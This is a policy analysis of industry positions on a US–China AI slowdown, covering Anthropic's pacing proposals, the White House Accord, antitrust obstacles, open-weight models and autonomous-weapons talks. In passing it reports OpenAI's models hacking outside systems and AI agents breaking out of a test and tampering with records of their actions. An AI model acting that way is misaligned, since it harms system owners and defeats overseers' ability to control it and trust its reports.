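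Amodei still holds "a hawkish position on China", as he told CBS News (Shultz, 2026, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes the third step as coordinating with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He welcomes the White House's move to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which followed Xi Jinping's visit in September. In a separate paper on the year 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI and credits export controls with preserving their advantage in computing power.

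Critics raise two objections to this combination. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but objects that Amodei never says how large a lead he wants or how China would react to an overwhelming one. A country that expects to fall permanently behind has little reason to accept a slowdown that would keep it there. The Toda Peace Institute argues that dangers on this scale call for a body with authority beyond the democracies, and wants the UN General Assembly to begin work on verification.

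A negotiator could also offer to relax export controls in return for inspections. Amodei, however, treats the controls as something to keep whatever happens in the talks, which leaves less to bargain with.

The six companies differ a good deal in how far they have gone:

| Company | Binding or voluntary | Place for China | Power to stop, or standards only | Who has spoken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Binding US law; coordination between governments abroad | Yes, in the third step, with export controls kept | US government could block a release | The company and its chief executive |
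| OpenAI | Binding US law; "compatible" standards abroad | Yes in the May proposal; not mentioned in September | Shared thresholds for slowing or stopping, with no enforcer named | The company |
| Google DeepMind | Voluntary commitments so far | Only through support for Amodei's plan | Standards | Hassabis on pacing; Google on testing and audits |
| Meta | Voluntary | Not addressed | Internal controls and outside audits | The company, by signing the White House Accord |
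| Microsoft | Voluntary | Only through support for Amodei's plan | Testing before release; shutdown mechanisms | Nadella on pacing; the company on the Paris Call |
| SpaceXAI | Voluntary | Only through support for Amodei's plan | Testing before release; outside audits | Musk on pacing; the company on testing and audits |

The testing in the last two rows dates from May, when Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department examine their new models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). Only Anthropic and OpenAI have described in any detail the rules they want. The main evidence that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and SpaceXAI support a slowdown with China is their friendly replies to another company's essay, and those replies are weak evidence of what their lobbyists would do once an agreement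 was drafted.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, seventeen days after Amodei's essay, President Trump and six executives signed something much weaker, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Microsoft did not sign. "Super intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI in general, which he ordered federal agencies to adopt the same day.

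The accord says companies should have four layers of control. They should monitor their models' abilities and behavior during training and use, and keep the models from accessing systems without authorization. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor should check it again. A committee of independent board members should receive all the reports and make sure the company fixes the problems they reveal. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

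None of this is legally binding. Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves. The text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president used the occasion to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

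Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks presented it as companies "accepting responsibility" for safety. In Congress, supporters of a law can point out that the companies have already accepted outside audits in principle, so a statute would only hold them to their word. Opponents can say that a law is unnecessary because the companies are already doing what it would require.

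The four layers do not limit how fast a company may improve its models, and they involve no other country. Huang could sign the accord within weeks of rejecting a slowdown, which shows how little it requires on that point. In November, Amodei wrote that the accord had advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators. The comparison is generous, since an auditor who checks whether controls work may see far less than an evaluator who works among the staff all year.

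### Money, delays and bills

The companies' finances give critics their easiest argument. Anthropic filed a draft for a stock market listing in early June, around the time of Amodei's first essay, and went public in the fall. Its leaked prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Basu. The company also claimed a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company calling for a slower race was winning it at the time.

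A coordinated slowdown would tend to keep the leading companies ahead, and Amodei argues that developers can pace their work without giving up commercial advantage. Venture investors and open-model developers go further and say that such rules exist to protect the leaders. Anthropic's interests and its stated fears therefore both favor a slowdown, and readers can't tell from the essays how much each one motivates the company. The warning in the prospectus doesn't settle the question either, because securities law requires companies to tell investors about serious risks.

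How long a slowdown Anthropic could withstand depends partly on its spending commitments. It has committed to about $895 billion in future spending, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). It could keep selling existing models while it paused work on new ones. But a halt of several years, of the kind MIRI wants, would leave it paying for far more computing power than it needed, because its models were no longer improving.

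OpenAI's record is mixed too. On the day of the accord, Altman said the company would delay its own stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", while it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. The New York Times reported the same day that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. That report makes the company's promise to stop unilaterally when the risk is too great less credible.

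Anthropic has accepted larger visible sacrifices than its competitors. On November 30, Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next model, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post about the announcement, puts the delay at six weeks or more, from November to January. The delay applies to pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, while smaller-scale research continues. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on improving its successors.

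Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project estimate that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Investors do not seem to have minded the delay. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh.

The 14-day wait is a shorter version of the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants to write into law. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested waits of 14 and 60 days in the AI Futures Project's model of how AI research might accelerate. In the model, a 14-day wait postponed superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The total delay is longer than a single wait because the wait recurs with each new generation of AI models. It is still modest because researchers spend each wait using the previous AI model, which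 is only slightly worse.

On those figures, each additional day of waiting delays superintelligence by about two days. If that held for longer waits, a company would have to hold back every new model for about six months to gain one year of delay, and Amodei hopes for one or two. This is a rough estimate from one speculative model. The waiting period is also only one of five principles he proposes for legislation. The others are risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, and a broader rule for pacing the frontier. But the waiting period falls so far short that it cannot produce most of the delay he hopes for.

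Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In September he thought Amodei was offering to slow from 90 kilometers an hour to 50. After reading the November essay, he changed the second figure to 85. This comparison is harsh on a company acting alone, since Anthropic had said all along that a long pause by one developer would achieve nothing. It would be fairer as a criticism of the 60-to-90-day rule, because that would apply to every American frontier developer.

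Bills are another test of the companies' positions, because opponents can hold a company to a bill it has endorsed. In its September paper, OpenAI backs four California bills, on independent safety assessments, AI auditors, the protection of children, and screening orders for synthetic DNA. It names no federal bill, but says that Congress should act before adjourning and that it expects to support legislation that "materially raises the safety bar". Anthropic has supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois. In June it published its own legislative proposal on testing and promised to back it with substantial money.

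The federal bills that Amodei names in November are the MATCH Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act, according to Mowshowitz. All three concern controls on chips or chipmaking equipment and mainly target China. None would directly limit an American developer. The Chip Security Act could still help a later agreement, because it would require exported AI chips to have a way to confirm their location, which inspectors checking a slowdown would also need.

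None of the six companies appears to have endorsed the text of any treaty. The Paris Call, which three of them signed, comes closest, but it is not binding. A senator who asked the developers today what they would accept in a binding agreement with China could get a sympathetic answer from two of them, but few specifics from any. Their conduct so far is consistent with support for modest limits that apply to everyone, but it gives much less reason to think they would accept a slowdown lasting years.

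### The antitrust obstacle

American antitrust law makes it dangerous for the companies to agree to a slowdown among themselves rather than wait for governments. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Judges usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harms, but they condemn a few kinds without hearing any justification. An agreement to limit output is a standard example. Felstead explains that a coordinated pause has the same form, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop and release products.

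The legal risk depends on the design. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the problem. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement and little legal risk. If each signs a separate contract with a shared auditor, which runs the tests and calls the pauses, the scheme is easier to defend than a direct pact but still carries legal risk. A formal agreement among the companies is the riskiest version and also the most likely to work, because the commitments, notices, checks and penalties that would make a pause hold are also what a plaintiff would use to prove an illegal agreement.

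A safety justification might not protect companies from antitrust liability. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that it had banned its members from competing on price because cheap engineering endangered the public. The Court reasoned that Congress had already decided in favor of competition. Felstead thinks a judge might be more receptive to a defense based on catastrophic risk to third parties, but a company's lawyers still have to consider years of litigation, with damages tripled if they lose. He argued earlier, in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), that fear of antitrust liability can discourage even joint testing and the sharing of safety information.

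Amodei therefore asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover safety talks. Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one. On September 18, six days after the essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that public support for a slowdown by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

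The subscribers will have to show that an agreement existed. Under a 2007 Supreme Court decision, parallel behavior is not enough by itself to sustain such a case, even when it looks coordinated, as when executives praise the same essay on the same day. But even a weak suit can make companies more cautious. The White House Accord commits its signatories to regular meetings on safety standards, and the president's signature does not exempt those meetings from the Sherman Act.

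Few antitrust specialists favor a general exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request "a ruse" and explain how companies could hold safety talks without an exemption. The US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most of the experts who answered a question from the Chamber in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Felstead also wants guidance and warns that a broad exemption could become cover for ordinary collusion.

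Even if the Justice Department issued guidance or promised not to sue, private plaintiffs and state attorneys general could still bring antitrust suits against the companies. The Defense Production Act offers stronger protection because it lets the president approve voluntary agreements, which gives participants a defense against antitrust claims. But Congress wrote that law to secure supplies for national defense, and using it for an agreement to hold back a product would stretch that purpose.

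A statute that required developers to slow down would remove most of the antitrust problem, because companies that obey the law are not conspiring. Legislation implementing an international agreement could do this, which gives developers who really want a slowdown a reason to prefer a binding agreement to a private one. They can also lobby for it together. Since 1961 the Supreme Court has held that competitors who jointly petition the government for a law do not violate the Sherman Act, even if the law would restrain trade. The four companies in the subscribers' suit could sign a joint letter asking the Senate to approve a treaty that slowed them all down, but there is no sign that they have written one.

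## The case against: venture investors, open-model developers and trade associations

Much of the technology industry would refuse to sign such a letter. Days after Amodei's September essay, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wrote that every laboratory already has the "responsibility and incentive" to train its models safely and can do so without coordinating with the others. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said "we don't need any new laws" (Huamani 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*).

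The organized opposition consists mainly of venture investors, trade associations, and companies that build or use open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. They have written at length about American law but much less about treaties, so their position on a binding agreement is partly inferred.

### Present benefits, uncertain dangers

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank whose donors include technology companies, responded to the Sanders-Casar bill on the day the sponsors announced it. ITIF (2026) called a ban on advances in AI "a profound mistake" and said more capable systems could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. It argued that those benefits are already tangible while many of the most dire risks "remain speculative", so safety research and testing should continue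 alongside development.

A halt to AI research could also lead to deaths by delaying new treatments. If the research would produce a drug that saves 20,000 lives a year, a halt that delays the drug by five years would result in 100,000 deaths. Opponents of a halt say that its supporters weigh such losses against a probability of extinction that nobody knows how to measure. The investor Marc Andreessen made this point in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* when he asked what observation would prove the extinction forecast wrong. If no observation could, a ban that lasts until the danger has passed could last forever.

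That is a serious objection to a halt with no clear end. It has lost some force against the steps leading up to the forecast, because some of them could be tested. In 2023, for example, it was still speculative that AI agents would break out of a test and tamper with the records of what they had done, and the Hugging Face breach tested this. The objection is also weaker against a modest slowdown, under which people would keep the models they already have and lose only some months of improvement.

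ITIF's other main argument is that China "will not stop developing advanced AI simply because the United States does", so a ban would give China a strategic advantage and leave the underlying risks in place. Investors have made similar arguments for years. In Semafor's *The US 'must win' the AI race with China* (2025), Anjney Midha, then a general partner at the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, said of the race that "we must win".

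Like Amodei's version, this is an argument against the United States stopping alone, but not against an agreement that China joins and complies with. ITIF's statement does not address the bill's clause on seeking such agreements. ITIF's argument about lost benefits would still apply to a joint halt, since patients would wait just as long for the drug.

Zuckerberg adds that companies face "significant liability" if their models cause harm, which gives them enough reason to be careful. Liability works as a deterrent for ordinary accidents but works badly for a catastrophe, because a company can't pay out more than it is worth. The threat of a lawsuit is therefore no greater for a trillion-dollar disaster than for one that just bankrupts the company.

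Objections specifically to an international regulator come more often from the Trump administration than from the industry's policy papers, but they would matter a great deal in a ratification debate. One objection is that a regulator would move too slowly for frontier models, which change every few months. The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, and its members first changed its lists of controlled chemicals in 2019, the year after a nerve agent attack in England. Another objection is that the regulator would be hostile to American companies, which other governments have reason to restrain. When the European Commission named the first six companies subject to its Digital Markets Act in 2023, five were American.

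Good drafting could address part of this objection. Each government could license its own developers under common standards, while an international body checked only that the governments were doing so. Members could keep the technical limits in an annex and update it without ratifying the agreement again. But senators would then be consenting to limits they had not seen, which opponents would surely point out.

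### What the groups have said about a treaty

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) invests in open-weight developers such as Mistral and Black Forest Labs and helps fund Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes strict AI rules. The firm's central principle is that government should regulate harmful uses of AI and leave model development alone. It argues that prosecuting people who commit fraud is a more direct way to prevent it than making every toolmaker assess whether somebody might misuse the tool.

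a16z accepts more regulation than its reputation suggests. In *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, it proposes that a federal technical office test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological attacks or evading human control. The tests would give policymakers evidence to act on, but the roadmap does not ask for the office to license developers. a16z also supports limited antitrust exceptions so that companies can warn one another about criminals who misuse their models.

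The roadmap does not mention treaties. Internationally, a16z has emphasized technology partnerships with allied countries. A standards body of friendly governments might fit both positions, as long as its tests stayed informational. A halt or slowdown would not, because either would restrict development before anyone had been harmed. But a year after leaving the firm in 2025, John O'Farrell, its first outside general partner, suggested championing international cooperation on AI risk in a New York Times essay, *I was a V.C. Partner. We Can't Let Silicon Valley Buy Democracy*.

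Among trade associations, the US Chamber of Commerce represents businesses in general, NetChoice large internet companies, and the Chamber of Progress technology companies that want allies on the center-left. All three opposed SB 1047, the California AI safety bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. Their best-known AI campaigns concern domestic law. That record makes them likely to oppose a strict implementing bill, but it is little guide to how they would treat an agreement that replaced conflicting national rules with a single standard, which multinational companies often want.

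Not every group that favors technology opposes an agreement. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that works to speed up scientific and industrial progress, recommends using the government's AI talks with China to write joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and prepare verification measures. It describes this as creating "option value", meaning the United States could make an agreement later without having to decide now.

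### Why open-weight models are the hardest case

Once a developer posts the files that make up an open-weight model, thousands of people can copy them, and the developer cannot delete those copies, update them or see how they are used. Users can also retrain a copy to remove its safeguards. A company that keeps its weights private can cut off a dangerous customer or withdraw the model within hours.

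In July 2026, Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, nearly matched the best American models, and officials in Washington began to debate restrictions. Twenty-five companies and organizations, including a16z, Meta, Microsoft, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation, responded with a joint letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories concede that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are difficult to trace. They argue against prohibition because attackers will have advanced AI anyway and defenders need models of comparable ability.

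The Hugging Face breach supports them on this point. Commercial closed models refused on security grounds to analyze the attack logs, so the company used open models on its own machines, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). The attacking agents also came from a closed developer, OpenAI. But OpenAI could change its systems after the breach. If equally capable models had been available for download, nobody could have made every user change their copy.

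Startups value open-weight models because they can't be withdrawn once downloaded, which is also why regulators fear them. Engine's *Predicable, consistent policy and open source key to startup competitiveness* describes how, in June 2026, the administration issued export control directives over alleged security risks and Anthropic took two new models offline within days of releasing them. A startup that had built its product on one of those models would have suddenly lost access to it, but could have kept using an open-weight model on its own servers.

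Ramaswamy and Perault, policy specialists at a16z, warn in *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* (2026) of "bans in disguise", rules that permit open models on paper but that no open developer can obey. Their example is a law requiring developers to revoke a license, which they could not do because open source licenses are irrevocable by definition. They also want to keep open source's traditional exemption from export controls. An agreement that limited the release of weights would have to narrow that exemption, and the law that narrowed it would probably face a First Amendment challenge, because some federal courts treated source code as speech in the encryption cases of the 1990s.

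Because nobody can recall a model's weights after release, a binding limit has to apply earlier. Governments can limit training, require tests before release, or control the chips needed to train models and run them at scale. Each method would affect different people.

A rough calculation shows whom a training limit would reach. Assume that a developer rents Nvidia H100 chips for $2 an hour each and runs them at half their rated speed:

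| Operations in the training run | Where the threshold appears | Approximate rental cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | MIRI's draft: approval and monitoring above this | $11,000 |
| 10^24 | MIRI's draft: ban above this | $1.1 million |
| 10^25 | Sanders-Casar bill: pause from this level | $11 million |
| 10^26 | California's SB 53, a 2025 transparency law: definition of a frontier model | $110 million |

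Under MIRI's draft, a university group with an ordinary research grant could need international approval for an experiment, and a startup with a few million dollars could break the ban, while the California threshold would apply to neither.

Most academics and startups do not train large models from scratch. They adapt models that others have released. Retraining a model of ten billion parameters on 100 million tokens (word fragments) takes about 6 × 10^18 operations, less than a thousandth of MIRI's lowest threshold. These users need a steady supply of good models to adapt, so a rule that discouraged companies from releasing weights would hurt them much more than a limit on training.

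Several treaty terms could reduce the damage. A high compute threshold would exempt small developers. Governments could pay for the tests, which a16z's proposed federal office would make possible. Universities could study restricted models on secure machines without receiving the files. The agreement could also allow the release of any model well behind the frontier, since defenders would have had months to prepare for what it could do. Amodei favors something close to this last idea, with open-weight models tested as they approach the frontier, and he has "never advocated" banning them, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

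No exemption can fix the problem that algorithmic progress creates for a compute threshold. If algorithms keep improving at the threefold annual rate that Scher and colleagues estimate, a model that costs $110 million to train today would cost about $1.1 million in a little over four years. A fixed threshold would eventually leave small companies free to train and publish the models that the agreement was meant to control, while a threshold lowered to keep pace would eventually reach the startups and universities that it was supposed to spare. An exemption based on revenue would not solve this, because a company with no customers could release an equally dangerous model.

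A model published in any country is available in all of them, so an agreement that bound American developers but not Moonshot would mostly change where people got their models. Ramaswamy and Perault write that 80 percent of developers who build with open source AI tools already use Chinese ones. The newsletter essay *America First* offers a partial reply, suggesting that slowing the leading American developers would probably slow open models elsewhere, because part of those models' progress seems to depend on the leaders. That might delay open models, but their developers trail by only months.

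Supporters of open weights can also support international commitments. OpenAI signed the July letter a few days late and then signed the Paris Call along with Microsoft and Mistral. Mistral cannot apply the promised shutdown mechanisms to copies of its models that other people have already downloaded.

### Nvidia

Nvidia makes most of its money from chips, but its interests overlap with those of the open-model developers. Cheap open models leave customers with more to spend on hardware, which helps explain why Huang has defended them so energetically. According to Axios, companies' positions on open weights largely follow their business, with infrastructure companies in favor and frontier laboratories more skeptical.

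Huang has become firmer on the pace of development. In August 2026 he said that laboratories should pace themselves if they felt out of control. By mid-September he put the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*). He also told CBS News that the industry should go "as fast as we can".

Nvidia has opposed export controls for longer than it has opposed a slowdown. In May 2025 Huang called the American controls on China a failure and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to 50 percent. That July, Chinese regulators summoned the company over suspected backdoors in its chips, and within days it published a statement rejecting kill switches and backdoors. Foreign buyers have a reason to avoid chips that send information to the US government. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had built software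 that can show where its chips are, for customers who choose to install it. So Nvidia cannot object to location checks, which are mainly a defense against smuggling, on the grounds that they are technically impossible.

Nvidia's lobbying should therefore depend on an agreement's terms. It would almost certainly fight MIRI's draft, under which it would lose customers and large orders. A standards body for frontier models would do it very little harm. Its position on a verified slowdown with China is harder to predict. Nvidia would lose some sales if developers trained fewer large models, and it would have to accept tracking. But if American negotiators relaxed export controls in return for inspections, it could regain the Chinese market, which it has spent years trying to keep. Nvidia, which rejects a slowdown, could therefore be more willing to make that concession to Beijing than Amodei,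 who proposed a slowdown but wants to keep the controls.

### The regulatory capture argument

Many investors think the leading developers want regulation because it would protect them from competition. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that established companies often seek regulation and shape it to keep competitors out. Economists call this regulatory capture.

Regulation burdens small companies more than large ones partly because some compliance costs are fixed. If every developer had to pay $5 million a year for audits, that would be 0.05 percent of revenue for a company with $10 billion in revenue and 25 percent for a startup with $20 million. a16z points out that big companies can assign dozens of lawyers to the paperwork. Black Forest Labs has a legal team of four, according to an episode of the a16z policy podcast.

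In a 2023 interview, Andreessen applied an older comparison with Prohibition to AI regulation. Sincere Baptists had campaigned against alcohol, and bootleggers had profited from the ban. He said bad-faith actors had similarly co-opted legitimate calls for AI regulation, according to Fortune (2023). White House adviser David Sacks makes this accusation against Anthropic by name. He says the company uses fear to obtain strict rules that only it can easily follow, according to Fortune (2026). *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, compares this to letting the makers of brand-name drugs design the approval process for generics.

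The developers' own proposals offer critics some support. Hassabis wants a standards body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers, and expects that the industry would have to fund it. The largest developers would then presumably pay most of the salaries of their own examiners. Altman has proposed an international forum that would certify countries and companies, using access to frontier models and markets as leverage, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. A government that refused to join might lose access to OpenAI's products, so it would have to weigh its objections against its dependence on one of the companies being regulated. Axios also notes that startups and open-source developers would find certification much harder than OpenAI, Google or Anthropic would.

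Amodei answered the charge in August, in a public exchange with the investor Gavin Baker. He said Anthropic designs its proposals to slow the leaders and favor smaller competitors. SB 53, which Anthropic supported, exempts companies below $500 million in revenue. The testing Anthropic recommends is stricter for frontier models than for weaker ones. Its preferred form of pacing would limit only the best models, so that everyone behind could catch up.

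The first example is slightly overstated. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, but a smaller company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must still publish a transparency report and disclose serious incidents. In practice this affects very few startups, so the broader point holds that a law can place most of its costs on the companies that can best afford them.

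Amodei's point about pacing is the more important one. If an agreement made every developer slow down by the same proportion, the leaders would stay ahead. If it capped only the most capable models, rivals would catch up while the leaders waited, so a leading company seeking a monopoly would have little reason to request such a cap. A licensing system protects the leaders, because new companies must satisfy the regulator before they can compete. Amodei has proposed both a cap on speed, which would reduce Anthropic's lead, and a government power to block releases, which could protect it.

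He also argues that AI concentrates power with or without regulation, since the best models require enormous amounts of computing, and that open weights merely shift some of that power to whoever owns the most chips. This seems right about the most advanced models, but he leaves out prices. Ramaswamy and Perault cite research estimating that switching from closed to open models in 2025 would have cut average prices by more than 70 percent and saved customers $25 billion. Even if the true savings are much smaller, closed developers would gain a great deal from an agreement that happened to remove their cheapest competitors.

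The motives of those who warn about AI do not show whether their warnings are true. In Andreessen's own comparison, bootleggers profited from Prohibition, but alcohol still damaged people's health. Senators could guard against regulatory capture by insisting on public money for testing, fees that rise with revenue, thresholds set by officials who do not come from the leading laboratories, and a right for small developers to appeal. A frontier developer that wanted the safety rules for their own sake would have little reason to resist these terms.

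## Defense contractors and national security think tanks

Companies and research institutes close to the Pentagon can argue, as venture investors cannot, that an AI agreement would weaken the armed forces. A senator who might accept an agreement that cost startups money would find it much harder to accept one that weakened the military. Some of these companies and institutes use this argument against almost any limit on AI. Others, including several institutes that take money from weapons makers, favor narrow deals with China.

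### The case for a free hand

The simplest argument against requiring a person in every decision is that people may be too slow. A missile skimming the waves at twice the speed of sound comes over a warship's radar horizon about 30 kilometers away and arrives roughly 45 seconds later. A sailor can approve one shot in that time, but probably not a dozen shots at missiles from several directions. The US Navy has therefore had guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles since about 1980. If AI speeds up the rest of a battle in the same way, a country that keeps a person in every decision could lose to one that doesn't.

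Jamming is another reason to want autonomy. If the enemy blocks a remotely piloted drone's radio link, the drone is useless unless onboard software can finish the attack. Both sides jam heavily in Ukraine, and The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026) mentions media reports that fully autonomous systems have begun to appear there.

Autonomy also matters for deterring China, which can build ships and missiles faster than the United States. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a program to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. An agreement that banned autonomous weapons would force the United States to buy more crewed ships and aircraft or accept a weaker deterrent in the Pacific.

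Another objection is that some countries could cheat, which can put those that comply at a disadvantage. The difference between a piloted drone and an autonomous one may be a software update, which an inspector can't see from outside. Opponents of arms control also point out that the Soviet Union expanded a secret germ weapons program after joining the 1972 ban on biological weapons.

These are good arguments against banning all autonomous weapons, especially defensive ones. But if the United States is free to develop them without limits, so is everyone else, and cheap autonomous drones may most benefit weaker states and armed groups that could never afford an aircraft carrier. Commanders also have reasons to want limits on unpredictable machines. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, highly automated American Patriot batteries shot down a British jet and a US Navy jet, killing three allied airmen.

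The case against limits on frontier training is also weaker than the case against limits on weapons. A gun that shoots down missiles does not need a model trained with 10^25 operations. But cyber operations, intelligence analysis and war planning might well benefit from one, so the Pentagon would still lose something if frontier training were halted.

### What the contractors sell and what they have said

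Palantir, which makes data analysis software for armies and spy agencies, has been the most outspoken. In April 2026 the company posted a 22-point summary of a book by its chief executive, Alex Karp. According to DW, the summary treats AI weapons as inevitable and says the only question is who builds them and why. It also warns that adversaries will press ahead while others debate.

In September, Karp said that people who want to pause AI are out of touch with reality, but that he would strongly favor a complete pause if the United States had no adversaries, according to Sina Finance's *Palantir CEO称暂停AI如同让对手获胜* (2026). Amodei is less open to a pause, calling it undesirable as well as infeasible. In principle, an agreement that also stopped China would meet Karp's objection, though it is unclear what proof of Chinese compliance would satisfy him.

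Palantir's CEO has also complained recently about domestic law. *Palantir CEO warns US against Europe's AI regulation path* (Moriarty, 2026) reports that he believes Europe "regulated itself out of business" and that he urged the Trump administration not to ban open models.

Palantir's best-known military product is the Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, drone video and other data and proposes targets to officers. A treaty requiring human judgment over the use of force would do Palantir little harm, because officers already make that decision. A halt on frontier training would hurt the company more, since it builds its software around other companies' models, which would stop improving.

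Anduril would have much more to lose from a weapons treaty. The company, which Palmer Luckey co-founded in 2017, sells drones, missiles, undersea vehicles and the software that coordinates them. Luckey has argued in public talks that there is nothing morally superior about a landmine that cannot tell a school bus from a tank. This is a fair reply to the view that less intelligent weapons are more humane. But a buyer needs to know that the new weapon can make that distinction, which is an argument for strict testing.

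The position of the large traditional contractors, such as Lockheed Martin, RTX and Northrop Grumman, is harder to determine. Neither they nor their main trade groups, the Aerospace Industries Association and the National Defense Industrial Association, are known for a public campaign about AI treaties. This does not mean they would accept one. A public campaign would gain them little, because no AI treaty is before the Senate and the government that buys their products already opposes a binding treaty on autonomous weapons.

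Contractors' interests also conflict. RTX makes the Phalanx, a ship's gun that can find and fire at incoming missiles by itself, so it would want an exception for defensive weapons. Lockheed earns about a quarter of its revenue from the F-35, a crewed fighter. A limit on autonomous aircraft would protect the F-35 from cheaper competitors, including the drones that Anduril and General Atomics are developing to fly beside Air Force pilots. But Lockheed also sells missiles that can search for a target on their own, and a broader limit on autonomous weapons could restrict those.

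Defense contractors have opposed an international limit on their sales before. The Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary arrangement among 35 countries, long treated large drones much like cruise missiles, which made the drones hard to export. General Atomics and other American drone makers pressed for looser rules for years, and the first Trump administration loosened them in July 2020. Contractors would probably work at least as hard against a binding AI treaty that would limit their sales.

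### The talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for over a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. The treaty restricts particular weapons through separate protocols, including one from 1995 that bans lasers designed to blind people. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants governments to negotiate a new protocol on autonomous weapons, and warns in *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* that these weapons are already spreading fast.

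On September 4, 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years, a group of government experts agreed on a report with the elements of a possible agreement. The report includes a working description of an autonomous weapon, which the group had been unable to produce for years. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair explained that the description depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its maker designed it for.

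This description would seem to exclude a weapon that can attack only a tank column its operators have already picked out. It would cover a weapon that can search a valley for tanks and choose which to attack, even if the contractor sold it mainly for reconnaissance and called the autonomous mode a secondary feature. Supporters of a treaty want to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, so fitting the description would not by itself make a weapon illegal.

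Human Rights Watch (2026) blames Russia and the United States, among others, for changes that removed the report's references to design and development, ethics, predictability, reliability and traceability. The changes also narrowed the relevant law from all international law to the law of war. Contractors probably benefit most from the removal of design and development, because rules on those would apply to their own engineers, while rules on use apply to armed forces.

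The United States mainly argues that the law of war already covers autonomous weapons. In a 2024 submission, it said that this law supplies the prohibitions and regulations, and that governments should clarify how to apply them. The law forbids armies to attack civilians deliberately or fire indiscriminately, whether a soldier or a computer chooses the target.

The Red Cross answers that the existing rules do not adequately address the particular risks of autonomous weapons. Someone who launches one may not know who or what it will strike, and so can't judge beforehand whether the attack is lawful. American officials can reply that launching it would then already be illegal. A specific rule would still be useful because it could set out in advance what every army should test and when an operator should keep watch, whereas under a general rule lawyers are left to argue about those things after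 people have died.

The other American argument is that a treaty would be premature. A State Department spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2023) that negotiating a binding text was "likely to fail" while governments disagreed so deeply about what they were regulating. The spokesperson said governments should first clarify how existing law applies, and could responsibly develop a treaty only after that.

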